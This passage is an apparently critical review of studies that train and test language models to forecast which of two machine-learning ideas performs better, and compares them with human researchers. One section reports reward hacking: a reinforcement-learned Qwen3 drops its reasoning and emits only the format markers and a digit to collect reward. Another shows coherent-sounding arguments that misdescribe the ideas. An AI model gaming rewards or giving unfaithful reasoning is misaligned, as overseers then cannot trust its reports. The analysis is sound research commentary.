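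The trained models' probabilities improved less than their choices. After label training, Qwen3's *Brier score*, the average squared error of its probability forecasts, fell from 0.25 to 0.17 (lower is better, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25). Mule and colleagues take this as good calibration, meaning that the model is right about 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. But their more direct measure of calibration, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, rose from about 9 to 14 percentage points, so calibration got somewhat worse even as the model chose winners more often. Anyone who wanted to run only the experiments with a forecast above, say, 80% would first have to correct the model's probabilities using pairs with known results.

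### Rewarding the right answer

A digit alone gives a researcher no reason to trust the prediction, so Mule and colleagues also used *reinforcement learning* to train a model that writes an argument before its answer. The model receives a numerical reward for each argument and answer it writes, and training makes outputs with higher rewards more likely. This method doesn't require anyone to supply correct arguments in advance.

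The reward depends on the answer and the output's format, but not on the content of the reasoning. A correct answer earns 3 points and a wrong one loses 3. The output also earns 0.5 for including the marker that opens the reasoning and 0.5 for writing "Answer:" before the final digit, and loses 0.5 for each one it omits. A well-formatted output therefore scores 4 if the answer is correct and −2 if it is wrong.

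For each pair, the model produces four outputs, and training compares each output's reward with the average of the four. If three are right and one is wrong, all in the proper format, the rewards are 4, 4, 4 and −2, with an average of 2.5. Each correct output is 1.5 above the average and the wrong one is 4.5 below it, so training makes the correct outputs more likely and the wrong one much less likely. If all four give the same answer in the same format, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from that pair.

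The study uses two variants of this method. *Dr. GRPO* skips the original method's step of dividing the differences by their spread. *DAPO* gives every word of the four outputs equal weight, and loosens the limits on how much one update can change the model, to encourage exploration. Both are meant to correct a bias in the original method that affects output length.

Reinforcement learning from scratch produced incomplete arguments, so Mule and colleagues first trained the model to imitate example arguments from two sources. For 170 training pairs, the paper that reported both results also explained why one method had done better, and a language model rewrote the explanation as a step-by-step argument. The other examples came from GPT-5, which wrote arguments for 2,125 pairs, and the researchers kept the 1,369 that reached the right answer.

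Imitation alone achieved little. Qwen3 scored 37.5% after training on the examples from papers and 25.5% after training on those from GPT-5, about the same as with no training. The earlier arithmetic suggests why GPT-5's arguments helped so little. GPT-5 was right on 64% of those pairs, which is what a forecaster would score by knowing the winner 29% of the time and guessing otherwise. On that assumption, more than half of the arguments that passed the filter reached the right answer by luck. The much smaller set from papers helped more, perhaps because researchers wrote those explanations after seeing the results. But a reason that sounds convincing once the result is known may not help predict the next one.

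Reinforcement learning then raised the scores to 71.35% for the models that started with examples from papers, with both DAPO and Dr. GRPO, and to 68.9% for the model that started with examples from GPT-5. These scores are still 6 to 8 points below that of the model trained on labels alone, which predicts without giving an argument.

### When the arguments disappear

The version of Qwen3 trained directly with DAPO, without the examples first, scored 72.7%, the best of the models meant to reason, although it had stopped reasoning by then.

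For most of its training this model wrote out arguments. After about 23,000 steps the outputs became very long and the rewards dropped sharply. Mule and colleagues had set a limit of 3,600 tokens (words or pieces of words), so many outputs were probably cut off before they reached an answer. The outputs then shrank to nine tokens, just enough for the markers and the digit, and the rewards returned to their old level. This is *reward hacking*, in which a model earns the reward without doing what the reward was for. The format reward required a marker at the start of the reasoning but no reasoning after it, so a long argument only added ways to go wrong.

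Mule and colleagues tried to fix this by penalizing outputs under 600 characters and training the model to stay closer to the original model's way of writing. The model then started repeating three or four sentences before giving its answer.

Starting with examples helped with only one of the two variants, DAPO, under which the models kept writing coherent arguments. With Dr. GRPO, the arguments got shorter as training went on and often ended up as a superficial remark, such as that one idea was more recent, although the descriptions contain no dates.

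A model can argue coherently for one idea over another while misdescribing both. Mule and colleagues present one such argument as a success. The task is to train an image classifier on data with many wrong labels. The first idea trains two networks side by side. Each network selects examples that look correctly labelled, and the other learns from them. The networks discard more examples as training proceeds. The second idea keeps every example and corrects the error calculation for the known rate of mislabelling. The model argued that the first idea is better because it learns from all the data, while the second learns only from the clean part. This reverses how the two ideas use the data, but the model's answer still matched the recorded winner.

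One example cannot show how common this is. But Mule and colleagues present these arguments as showing the intuition behind a forecast, and a reader who knew the subject would have rejected this one, and perhaps the correct prediction with it. The reward did not depend on whether the arguments matched the descriptions, so there is little reason to expect them to be accurate. A useful next experiment would be to replace the argument with a different one and see whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the model did not base its choice on the argument.

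### Using the trained models on other pairs

A score on pairs from the same leaderboards as the training data may reflect knowledge of those leaderboards. Mule and colleagues therefore tested the same models, without retraining, on the 705 pairs from 2024 or later that were outside language processing. They also tested them on Wen and colleagues' pairs, and found no overlap between those pairs and the ideas in the models' training set.

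| Model | Main test | Newer pairs, other fields | Pairs from Wen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, untrained, no reasoning | 20.1% | 3.6% | 2.7% |
| Qwen3, labels only | 77.1% | 45.7% | 63.4% |
| Qwen3, DAPO without examples | 72.7% | 46.0% | 65.9% |
| Qwen3, examples from papers, then DAPO | 71.4% | 48.4% | 61.8% |
| Qwen3, examples from papers, then Dr. GRPO | 71.4% | 49.1% | 67.5% |
| Qwen3, examples from GPT-5, then DAPO | 68.9% | 41.1% | 56.5% |
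| Llama 3.1, labels only | 56.5% | 31.2% | 41.9% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 61.1% | 46.0% | – |

On the newer pairs, the trained versions of Qwen3 fell to between 41% and 49%, and GPT-5 scored 46%. Mule and colleagues describe most of their models as on a par with GPT-5 or better. "On a par" is fair, but the evidence that any of them is better is weak. The best one led by 3.1 points, or about 22 of 705 pairs, and one leaderboard can contribute many related pairs. On the 52 pairs with papers only from 2025, the best trained model got 30 right and GPT-5 got 25, which is even weaker evidence of a lead.

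Both did poorly in absolute terms. Mule and colleagues report consistency rates of about 80% for these models on the newer pairs, and at that rate guessing would score about 40%. The best trained model averaged roughly 59% accuracy, the label-trained model 56% and GPT-5 54 or 55%. The label-trained model averaged 80% on the main test, so most of its advantage over guessing disappeared. Some of the drop must be due to the close pairs, which this test includes and the main test leaves out.

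The results on Wen and colleagues' pairs are better. The best Qwen3 scored 67.5%, which is well above what a consistent guesser could expect but almost ten points below the 77.0% scored by the system Wen and colleagues propose, a fine-tuned GPT-4.1. Mule and colleagues emphasise a 16-point lead over GPT-4.1, but that compares Qwen3 with the 51.4% GPT-4.1 scored before fine-tuning. The comparison with the fine-tuned system isn't quite fair to either model. GPT-4.1 had trained on pairs made in the same way as the test and could look up papers, while Qwen3 had neither advantage. But Qwen3 came out in 2025 and may have been trained on some of the test papers, which GPT-4.1 could not have been. The claim that a small model is enough is therefore only partly right. An eight-billion-parameter model can learn a good deal of the skill, but no small model has matched the fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on this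 test.

Visible reasoning doesn't seem to explain which models transfer best. The Dr. GRPO version scored highest on both outside tests, though its arguments had shrunk to superficial remarks. On the pairs from Wen and colleagues, the version that had stopped giving arguments scored 65.9%, while the DAPO version, which still argued coherently, scored 61.8%. If reinforcement learning does help a model generalise, the benefit seems to come from how it changes the model and not from the text the model writes before answering. The learning rate may matter. It was forty times lower in the reinforcement learning runs than in label training, so each step changed the model less.

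Mule and colleagues also tested whether the trained models' predictions take the benchmark into account. In the audio example from the previous section, Qwen3 correctly picked the Efficient Audio Transformer on one benchmark and its rival on the other. For a broader check, they used the newer pairs where the winner on a leaderboard's overall ranking differs from the winner on a single metric. The Dr. GRPO version was right on 61% of these and GPT-5 on 33%. However, there are only 51 such pairs, and the label-trained Qwen3 also scored 33%, so the 61% may partly reflect singling out the best of several models after seeing the results.

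Qwen3's poor result on the newer pairs is more likely due to the kind of comparison than to unfamiliar subjects. Unfamiliar subjects alone can't explain it, because the pairs from Wen and colleagues also include computer vision and robotics, and Qwen3 did much better on those pairs. Pairs from a single paper usually set a new method against older baselines, and the leaderboards used for training are full of similar contests between newer and older work. The 705 newer pairs all come from papers published within a short period, and many are close. A model that had learned how contests between newer and older work usually end would do well on the first kind of pair and badly on the second, which is roughly what happened. Training a model on single-paper pairs and testing it on close pairs of ideas from the same year would show how much skill remains when it can't rely on that pattern.

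## Comparing the model with machine learning researchers

Researchers regularly choose between ideas, so they are the obvious standard for judging a model's predictions. A model that is right 65% of the time could save researchers a lot of wasted effort if their own predictions are no better than chance, but it would be of little use if they already pick the better idea 75% of the time. Mule et al. and Bansal et al. compared models only with other models. The main evidence about people comes from Wen et al., who studied 25 researchers.

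### The judges and their task

Most of the researchers worked on language processing, so Wen and colleagues chose five popular topics from that field: long inputs, alignment (getting a model to behave as its developers intend), reasoning, agents, and efficient models. They sampled 6 to 12 idea pairs per topic from their test set, 45 in total, and five researchers judged the pairs in each topic.

For each pair, a judge first reported whether they had already read either idea, then picked a winner and wrote a reason. This took 9.1 minutes on average. The study excluded three of the 225 answers because the judges had read both ideas, leaving 222.

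Of the 25 judges, 68% had published on their assigned topic, and the others had read widely about it. They had written 18.6 papers on average, ranging from 2 to 90. The average of 1,274 citations is less informative, because one judge had 14,378, about 45% of the group's total. The average h-index was 8.9 (an h-index of 9 means nine papers with at least nine citations each). The group seems to have been a mix of junior and established researchers, probably much like the people who decide what to try next in a typical laboratory.

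Each judge received $50 for completing a topic, whether or not their answers were right. At the average speed, that was about $37 an hour for nine pairs. The students who checked the test pairs had a stronger incentive to be accurate, since they earned $5 per pair, lost $3 if someone found a mistake in their work, and gained $3 for finding someone else's. The judges had much less at stake than a researcher choosing a project for the next six months, though they may have tried just as hard.

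### How large is the lead?

Wen and colleagues combined the five judges' answers on each pair by majority vote. They also calculated a "ceiling" for human performance by keeping only the most accurate judge on each topic. The table converts the published percentages into counts and adds 95% confidence intervals calculated with Wilson's method, which suits small samples.

| Forecaster | Pairs right, out of 45 | Accuracy | 95% interval |
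|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of five judges | 22 | 48.9% | 35% to 63% |
| Best judge on each topic | 27 | 60.0% | 45% to 73% |
| Fine-tuned GPT-4.1 with retrieval | 29 | 64.4% | 50% to 77% |

The system beat the majority by seven pairs, or 15.6 percentage points. If the two sets of answers were independent, the 95% interval for this difference would run from −5 to +36 points. The system beat the best judges by two pairs, or 4.4 points, with an interval from −16 to +24. Both results are compatible with no lead, or with a small lead for the humans.

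Because the system and the judges answered the same pairs, a better test would count only the pairs that exactly one of them got right. If the system got all 22 of the majority's correct pairs plus seven more, the split would be seven to nil, and a gap that large would arise by chance 1.6% of the time. If the system missed two of the 22, the split would be nine to two and the probability 6.5%. If their successes were unrelated, the split would be about fifteen to eight and the probability 21%. The lead passes the usual 5% threshold only if the system missed at most one of the 22, and the study does not report how many it missed.

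Wen and colleagues say the system beat the experts "by a large margin", and the NeurIPS version repeats both percentages. The estimated margin is large, and it is more likely than not that the system was better than the majority, but 45 pairs are too few to establish how much better. Most of the doubt is about how well the humans do the task, since the system's score of 77% on the full test set shows that it can do it.

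### Which way the comparison leans

The figure for the best judges overstates human skill, because Wen and colleagues picked those judges using their scores on the same pairs. If five people tossed coins to judge nine pairs, the best of their five scores would average about 6.2 out of nine, or 69%. The real best judges scored 60%, which is lower, though luck could explain the difference. Their score is therefore no evidence that any of the 25 had real skill at this task. It is also a poor standard for the system, whose 64.4% is also below the 69% expected from the best of five coin-tossers.

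The two-order scoring rule puts the system at a disadvantage, because each judge saw a pair only once and could not lose a point by changing their answer. For example, if the system's choice changed with the order on four of the 45 pairs, its average accuracy over the two orders would be 31 out of 45, or 69%.

The pairs also seem to have been harder than usual. The paper's introduction calls them "challenging", although its description of the study says only that they were sampled by topic. The system would have got about 35 right at its usual 77% accuracy, and would score 29 or lower by chance only about 4% of the time. Researchers would probably do better on easier pairs too, so it would be wrong to compare the system's 77% on the full test with the judges' 48.9%.

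The judges probably also had less information than the system. The system read summaries of related papers before answering, but Wen and colleagues do not say whether the judges could look anything up. Even if they could, nine minutes leaves little time to find and read a paper. A researcher would read for days before spending months on an idea, so the study measures experts' quick guesses rather than their careful judgment.

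Practice may matter even more, given how much GPT-4.1 gained from its training pairs. The judges had years of research experience but no practice or feedback on this task. Nobody has tested whether practicing on a few hundred solved pairs would improve researchers' forecasts.

The study kept answers from judges who had read one of the two ideas, which should have raised their score. A paper that proposes a new method usually reports how it did against the older one, so a judge who had read that paper might have remembered the result. If so, their score of 48.9% is even less impressive.

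### Agreement without accuracy

The judges agreed with the majority 75.1% of the time, which Wen and colleagues compare to the 75.8% agreement between reviewers at the NeurIPS conference in 2021. Much of the judges' agreement comes from the way it was measured, because each judge's own vote helps to decide the majority. This helps explain how they could agree so often but be right only half the time.

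Five coin-tossers would also agree with their own majority quite often. Of the 32 equally likely sets of answers, 2 are unanimous, 10 split four to one, and 20 split three to two. On average the majority contains

(2 × 5 + 10 × 4 + 20 × 3) / 32 = 3.44 people out of five,

or 69%. The real judges were only about six points above that. Any two of them must have agreed with each other on somewhere between 55% and 63% of pairs, compared with 50% for coin-tossers. This surplus is small but too large to put down to luck. The judges did share some beliefs about what works, but those beliefs had little to do with which idea won.

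Taking the majority vote of independent, equally accurate judges improves accuracy only if each is right more than half the time. For example, if five such judges are each right 55% of the time, their majority is right 59% of the time. The average judge in this study was probably right on about 49% of pairs, assuming that judges sided with the majority equally often when it was right and when it was wrong, so majority voting probably didn't help.

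*The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) gives a clearer example from another field. Fifteen specialists in getting website visitors to buy or sign up predicted the winners of 50 A/B tests, in which a company shows two versions of a page to different visitors. They were right 48.5% of the time, and their majority was right on 24 of the 50. Yet their agreement was far above chance, with an average kappa of 0.53 between any two of them (kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement). The study estimates how many independent opinions this represents. When *n* people's answers have an average correlation of *ρ*, they are worth about

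*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent people. With *n* = 15 and *ρ* = 0.54, this is 1.8. Asking another fifteen specialists with the same training would therefore add almost nothing. The specialists' confidence was no help either, since the answers they felt sure about were right 49.3% of the time.

For the same reason, a test that scores people against an expert's opinion does little to measure their foresight. In *SciΠvot* (2026), thirteen PhD students and postdocs read the records of research projects and chose between two plans, with an AI assistant available to explain the records. In 182 of 248 cases (73.4%), they picked the plan that the senior researcher had preferred. This shows that junior researchers can often work out what a senior one would want, but not that the preferred plan worked better.

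### What reviewers expected and what happened

The 25 judges chose between two ideas. Researchers more often judge a single proposal, such as a grant application or a student's plan. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) tested how well such judgements hold up once someone has carried out the proposal.

A follow-up study used ideas from the earlier study led by Si, in which reviewers had scored human and model proposals from 1 to 10. All the ideas were new prompting methods, and the model's came from an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Forty-three researchers each received a randomly chosen proposal on a topic they knew, and had three months to run the experiments and write a short paper. They could change details such as the datasets, but not the method. A new group of 58 reviewers then scored the papers and code without knowing where the ideas came from. Each project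 had four or five reviewers, who spent an average of 52.5 minutes on each review.

The table shows the average scores before and after the experiments, and the rank correlation between the two.

| Score | Human ideas (19): before, after | Rank correlation | Model's ideas (24): before, after | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91, 4.90 | −0.15 | 5.78, 4.73 | 0.08 |
| Excitement | 4.40, 4.48 | 0.18 | 5.65, 3.90 | −0.39 |
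| Effectiveness | 4.83, 4.78 | −0.09 | 6.00, 4.13 | 0.11 |
| Overall | 4.60, 3.97 | 0.12 | 5.38, 3.41 | −0.09 |

Of these, effectiveness is the closest to a forecast of benchmark results. On the later review form, a 3 means that the method mostly matches existing ones, a 5 means mixed results, and a 6 means noticeable gains on some datasets. The model's ideas therefore fell from about a 6 to below a 5.

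For the human ideas, the average forecast was almost exactly right. But choosing among ideas requires ranking them, and the rank correlations for effectiveness are close to zero in both groups. A reviewer's high score for a proposal was therefore a poor guide to whether it would work better than another. The samples are small, so a moderate correlation remains possible, and disagreement among reviewers would also bring the correlations closer to zero. Even the correlation of −0.39 for excitement could be due to chance.

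The second panel gave the human ideas almost the same scores for novelty, excitement and effectiveness as the first panel did, so stricter reviewing can't explain the whole drop in scores for the model's ideas. It may explain part of the fall in the overall score, which dropped for both groups.

The reviewers' comments suggest a better explanation. Before the experiments, many reviewers scored a proposal on the assumption that it would work. One wrote, "Assuming the experiments are successful and thorough, it would be a solid paper", and added that the outcome was hard to predict. After the experiments, almost all reviewers considered the results, and many noticed problems that the first panel had rarely mentioned, such as weak baselines, high computing requirements or unsuitable metrics. One of the model's proposals relied on a dataset that turned out not to exist.

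Early reviewers also praised some plans that nobody carried out. One of the model's ideas, "Sociolinguistic Role-Play Prompting", included a study in which native speakers and cultural experts would rate the outputs, and a reviewer thought this could be a major contribution. The researcher who ran the project replaced the human raters with a language model to save time and money, and a later reviewer criticised the lack of human evaluation. In all, six of the model's 24 ideas had a planned human evaluation replaced in this way. However, the gap between the two groups remained when Si and colleagues excluded those six.

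These results fit the near-chance score of the 25 judges, but they come from a different task. A reviewer who rates a single proposal has to decide what counts as a 6, which isn't necessary when comparing two ideas. The 43 ideas were also all prompting methods, which often produce small and unstable gains. Researchers may well be better at predicting the effects of larger changes, such as training on ten times as much data.

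### A weakness for complicated methods

If researchers share beliefs that do not predict results, one may be that more sophisticated methods work better. Wen and colleagues looked at pairs in which the more mathematically complex idea lost, and report that people were often misled while the system was not. This subset must be small, because they had human answers for only 45 pairs. Low accuracy on it is also weak evidence of bias by itself, because people guessing at random would get about half of these pairs wrong. The evidence would be stronger if the same people did clearly better on pairs in which the more complex idea won.

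Zheng and colleagues describe a similar case, in which two programs predicted subjective ratings of questions and answers, such as how helpful an answer was. One program used a complex neural network, and the other used LightGBM, which combines many small decision trees. People preferred the neural network, but LightGBM performed better. The language model had picked LightGBM because the dataset had only about 5,500 examples, few enough that a large network might learn their quirks instead of a general pattern. Zheng and colleagues present this as the model outperforming human intuition, but they do not say how many people they asked, and a single case chosen as an illustration is only anecdotal evidence.

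### People and models on related tasks

Later studies have compared people with models on related tasks, and neither has consistently done better. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), both researchers and ten leading models often failed to predict the results of six AI experiments, even though the researchers included the person running each experiment. *TasteVal* also has a human baseline, but its 24 experts chose experiments instead of predicting winners.

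People did better in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026). They received the same packets of evidence as GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and answered questions about 100 advances related to AI, skipping any they recognised. They were better than GPT-4o at judging whether an advance was feasible, how it would work and when it would happen. On timing, they scored 0.65 and GPT-4o scored 0.54. This suggests that people can forecast research reasonably well when they have relevant evidence, which the 25 judges may not have had. It doesn't show that people are ahead today, because current models are much stronger than GPT-4o.

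In the natural sciences, *SciPredict* (2026) found that experts predicted about 20% of experimental outcomes correctly, within the models' range of 14% to 26%. Nearly three quarters of the experts had doctorates, and the study matched them to questions in their own fields. They answered each question twice, the second time with background material. However, they could tell which outcomes were predictable without running the experiment, so a laboratory could act on their predictions in those cases and test the others. Wen and colleagues asked their judges only for a choice and a reason, so their study cannot show whether machine learning researchers also know when to trust their own guesses.

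## Checking whether the model relies on superficial cues

A fine-tuned model can learn superficial features of winning ideas without learning why those ideas win. For example, if winners usually had longer descriptions in the training pairs, the model could raise its score just by preferring long descriptions. Its predictions would then be no use to a researcher, who could make any idea look promising by writing a longer description. Wen and colleagues tested their model for such cues, as did Mule and colleagues.

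### Splitting the pairs by a cue

The usual test is to split the pairs by whether a given cue favors the true winner or the loser, then compare the model's accuracy on the two groups. Suppose the longer idea wins in 60 of 100 pairs. A model that always picks the longer idea scores 60% overall, which looks like modest skill, but it scores 100% on the pairs where the longer idea won and 0% on the rest. A model that ignores length should score about the same on both groups.

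Most models will fall somewhere between. If a model follows the cue on a share *w* of the pairs and judges the rest on their merits with accuracy *a*, its accuracy is

*w* + (1 − *w*)*a* where the cue helps, and (1 − *w*)*a* where it misleads.

The difference is *w*, so a gap of ten points suggests that the cue determines the model's choice in about one pair in ten. This assumes that the two parts are otherwise equally hard, which often isn't true. For instance, averaging the predictions of several models usually improves accuracy, so a good forecaster will favour ideas that use averaging and will do worse on the unusual pairs where it didn't help. A gap is therefore a reason to suspect that the model uses something irrelevant, but it doesn't prove it.

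### Length, names and wording

The table shows the swap-consistent accuracy of the trained versions of Qwen3 on different parts of the leaderboard test that Mule and colleagues built.

| Version of Qwen3 | Longer idea wins | Shorter idea wins | Newer idea wins | Older idea wins | Same year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 78.5% | 75.8% | 84.9% | 69.7% | 65.4% |
| DAPO without examples | 78.7% | 66.3% | 77.6% | 73.0% | 60.9% |
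| Examples from papers, then DAPO | 77.4% | 64.7% | 78.2% | 60.5% | 64.9% |
| Examples from papers, then Dr. GRPO | 73.8% | 69.0% | 76.1% | 73.0% | 58.4% |
| Examples from GPT-5, then DAPO | 72.7% | 64.9% | 71.6% | 78.9% | 53.5% |

The label-trained model's accuracy hardly depends on which idea is longer, but the first two DAPO versions are about 12 points more accurate when the longer idea wins. For the version without examples, the gap reaches 20 points on the hard tier. A preference for longer ideas can't explain these models' scores, because the longer idea wins only 52% of the test pairs, and it more likely lowers their accuracy. The training pairs were also almost evenly balanced on length, so Qwen3 probably had this preference already, and training on labels removed more of it than reinforcement learning did.

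Wen and colleagues found that their system had a slight bias towards longer ideas, though it still recognised many losing methods with long descriptions. They also added the names of ten famous laboratories, such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, to the summary of the losing idea, and accuracy held up. Changing a cue while leaving the idea alone is a better method than splitting the pairs, because it compares two versions of the same pair. But laboratory names made this an easy test. The training summaries presumably didn't contain them, so the model couldn't have learned to associate them with winning during fine-tuning, and the test could only detect a bias that GPT-4.1 already had.

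Mule and colleagues instead changed the wording, using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to restate the winning idea in each pair. The label-trained model's score rose from 77.1% to 80.4%, while the score of the version trained on examples from papers and then with DAPO fell from 71.4% to 68.4%. The other three scores changed by about two points or less. These small effects show that the models don't depend on the exact wording of the winners' descriptions. However, since Gemini rewrote only the winners, its style marked the right answer in every pair. The label-trained model's gain of about 29 pairs might come from a slight bias toward Gemini's prose. Rewriting only the losers would show whether it does.

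Position matters little after training. The trained versions of Qwen3 made the same choice in both orders on more than 85% of these pairs.

A language model might favour its own ideas when predicting which will work. Bansal and colleagues checked for this by measuring how much higher each prediction was than the model's usual prediction for such an outcome, and comparing that with the other four models' predictions for the same idea. On average, models were more optimistic about their own ideas by 0.01 standard deviations of a task's outcomes (95% interval −0.06 to +0.08), so any self-preference here is very small.

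### Complexity and 288 other hypotheses

To find cues that testers might not think to check, Wen and colleagues used a language model to compare the ideas their system preferred with the ones it rejected. In each of 500 rounds, they gave the language model five random pairs of ideas, and it generated a hypothesis about how the two groups differed. One hypothesis was that the preferred ideas made more use of advanced probability and mathematics.

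For each hypothesis, a language model then judged whether the winning idea in each test pair had more of the feature than the losing one. Wen and colleagues dropped hypotheses for which the answer was yes in fewer than a quarter or more than three quarters of the pairs, which left 289. The table gives the system's accuracy for seven of them, in shortened wording, and the average for all 289.

| Feature | Winner has more of it | All other pairs |
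|---|---|---|
| Advanced probabilistic and mathematical techniques | 79.7% | 73.8% |
| Focus on specific application areas or tasks | 79.2% | 73.0% |
| More detailed technical description | 77.9% | 70.6% |
| New model architectures | 81.2% | 73.5% |
| Architecture and training tailored to particular data or tasks | 83.2% | 64.6% |
| Focus on specific domains, with mechanisms tailored to the problem | 80.6% | 62.0% |
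| New conceptual frameworks for representing and transferring knowledge | 81.6% | 61.2% |
| Average of all 289 | 81.3% | 68.5% |

A system that used only one of these cues would score close to zero on the pairs where that cue pointed to the wrong idea. The tested system's accuracy did not fall that low for any cue, so no single cue on the list can be the main thing it learned. The gap for mathematical complexity, which may have misled the human judges, is only six points.

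Wen and colleagues flagged a hypothesis if accuracy in the right-hand column fell below 62%, 15 points under the system's overall score. They flagged 34 and cleared 255. The cleared hypotheses still showed a gap, averaging 81.1% in the left-hand column and 69.4% in the right. The flagged ones averaged 82.1% and 61.3%, and typically described the preferred ideas as more complex or more specialised. Yet the abstract gives idea complexity as its example of a feature the system does *not* exploit. The evidence supports that claim for mathematical complexity but not for complexity in general. Wen and colleagues reply that complicated methods that fail are harder to spot, so 61% on those pairs is still a respectable score. That is a fair point, and the split doesn't show whether those pairs are harder or the model is biased.

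The measured gaps may also be smaller than the true ones. The right-hand column contains every pair for which the answer was no, including pairs where the two ideas hardly differed on the feature. If half the pairs were like that and the system scored its usual 77% on them, the 68.5% average would mean it scored only 60% on the pairs where the feature was misleading. The question was also always about the winning idea, so a language model that tended to answer yes would have put some misleading pairs in the wrong column.

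The 289 tests also overlap. Two hypotheses in the table concern a focus on specific domains or tasks, yet one has a gap of six points and the other nearly 19. Either the extra words about tailored mechanisms matter a great deal, or the language model's sorting of the pairs is rather noisy.

### Newness

Newness is a more plausible cue than length because it predicts the winner much better. Both groups removed dates from the descriptions, but a model can often guess them from the methods. For example, a method built on a recurrent network is probably from the 2010s, while one that fine-tunes a large chat model is more recent.

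In the leaderboard test, the newer idea wins 482 pairs and the older one 185. The remaining 202 pairs have two ideas from the same year. Although Mule and colleagues paired ideas only within groups of similar date, more than three quarters of the pairs compare ideas from different years. Consider a rule that picks the newer idea whenever the years differ and otherwise tosses one coin per pair:

| Tier | Newer wins | Older wins | Same year | Newness rule | Label-trained Qwen3 |
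|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 240 | 106 | 148 | 63.6% | 70.9% |
| Medium | 169 | 67 | 48 | 68.0% | 85.6% |
| Easy | 73 | 12 | 6 | 83.5% | 84.6% |
| All | 482 | 185 | 202 | 67.1% | 77.1% |

The rule uses no knowledge of machine learning, but it would beat GPT-5's 61.1% under the two-order scoring and match GPT-5's average accuracy. On the easy tier, it does nearly as well as the label-trained model. The rule has the advantage of being given the dates, which the models must infer. Even so, 67% would be a better baseline for this test than the chance level of 25% or 50%, which is far too low.

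The label-trained model is biased towards newer ideas. It scores 84.9% when the newer idea wins and 69.7% when the older one does, a gap of 15 points that is too large to put down to chance. Training would have encouraged this bias, since the newer idea won 57% of the training pairs and the older one only 18%. The hard tier gives better evidence of the bias than the easy tier, with a gap of 17 points and 106 pairs in the smaller group. Mule and colleagues highlight the easy tier, where the gap is 31 points and most of the other versions show a similar bias, but the older idea wins only 12 pairs there, of which the label-trained model got seven right.

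Mule and colleagues argue that newer ideas often are stronger, which must be partly right, since later researchers know what they have to beat and can build on it. But when a researcher is choosing what to try next, all the candidates are equally new, so the same-year pairs are the closest match to real use. On those pairs, the label-trained model scored 65.4%, with a 95% interval of about 59% to 72%, and the other versions scored between 53.5% and 64.9%. The best version still seems to have some skill, but much less than 77.1% suggests.

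Part of this drop comes from difficulty, because nearly three quarters of the same-year pairs are in the hard tier. But even within that tier, the label-trained model scored lower on same-year pairs (62.8%) than on pairs where the newer idea won (79.6%). Oddly, the model also did slightly worse on same-year pairs than on pairs where the older idea won. Perhaps ideas from different years also differ more in the size of the system behind them, and the model may have learned to guess that size.

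The model's explanations don't show whether it relies on these cues. The Dr. GRPO version, which made unfounded remarks that one idea was "more recent", did only three points better when the newer idea won. Of the two versions that kept writing coherent arguments, the one that started with examples from papers did nearly 18 points better when the newer idea won, and the one that started with examples from GPT-5 did seven points better when the older idea won. A tester who read the arguments would have suspected the Dr. GRPO version, which has the smallest gap of all.

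### Authors publish methods that win

Each pair that Wen and colleagues use comes from a single paper, which creates a further problem. Researchers rarely write a paper about a method that lost to existing ones, and they choose which existing methods to compare against. *Filter* methods for feature selection, which choose a model's input variables, are an example. According to *Bias in Filter Feature Selection Evaluation* (2026), many publications report that their new method beats almost every baseline, but results are more mixed when independent authors test the same methods. New methods also tended to win more often in papers that used fewer datasets and fewer competitors.

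A forecaster could therefore score well by recognising which of the two ideas is the authors' own. Papers often describe baselines briefly and sometimes unfairly, so to make this harder, Wen and colleagues had a language model summarise each baseline from the paper that introduced it, and discarded baselines whose papers they couldn't find. This removes differences in the amount of detail, but the relation between the two ideas can still reveal which is new. If one description amounts to the other plus a correction step, the longer one is almost certainly the new method.

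The rule against leakage probably makes the problem worse. It requires every test pair to include at least one idea published after 1 June 2024. In many papers from that period, only the authors' own idea will be new enough, so the rule would remove most comparisons between two baselines, where recognising the authors' method doesn't help.

Wen and colleagues tested whether the system favors newer ideas by dividing the pairs into those where the newer idea won, those where the older idea won, and those where the two came out within three months of each other. They report that accuracy was similar across the groups. This is the best evidence against the objection, because in most pairs where the older idea won, the source paper's own method must have lost. A forecaster that always picked that method would get nearly all of those pairs wrong, so if accuracy on them was close to the overall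 77%, the system was not following that rule.

The 77% is hard to judge because the text of the paper doesn't state how many pairs fall into each group. Always picking the newer idea would beat the system if newer ideas won 85% of the pairs, but would be far less accurate than the system if they won 60%. On the leaderboards, the newer idea won 72% of the pairs with different years, and single-paper pairs could well be more one-sided. The number of pairs won by the older idea also determines how much the test on those pairs can establish. With 158 such pairs, a tenth of the test set, an accuracy of 77% would have a margin of error of between six and seven points, small enough to rule out a pure preference for the newer idea. With 30 pairs, the margin would be about 15 points.

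Papers in which the new method scores lower than its baseline are also unusual. Such a method may still be worth publishing if it needs much less compute to run. Its description will probably mention the saving, and a model could learn that ideas presented as more efficient tend to be less accurate than their baselines. This pattern is useful to know, but it reflects why people publish papers as much as which methods work.

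### Many weak cues at once

Testing cues one at a time cannot rule out that a model combines many weak ones, even if the results are perfect. Suppose a forecaster understands nothing about machine learning but follows 21 cues, each of which independently points to the winner in 58% of pairs. If it picked the idea that most cues favour, it would be right on 77% of pairs, by the binomial distribution.

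When a tester splits the pairs by a single cue and that cue is wrong, the other twenty usually outvote it. The forecaster therefore still scores 69% where the cue misleads, compared with 83% where it helps. Wen and colleagues report similar averages of 68.5% and 81.3%, with 77% overall. Their limit of 62% would clear all 21 cues.

The close match doesn't mean that the fine-tuned GPT-4.1 works like this. Real cues overlap, so a forecaster would need more than 21 of them. The test also can't distinguish such a forecaster from a system that truly judged ideas, since both could produce the same figures. Wen and colleagues concede in their limitations that they cannot rule out reliance on spurious features, although they still state in the abstract of the NeurIPS version that they verify that the system does not exploit superficial ones.

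### Checks that would say more

The most direct answer to the worry about combined cues is to build the forecaster that uses only them. For each description, a tester could record the length, the number of components, the amount of mathematics, the frequency of certain words and an estimated year. A simple classifier then predicts from the differences between the two ideas:

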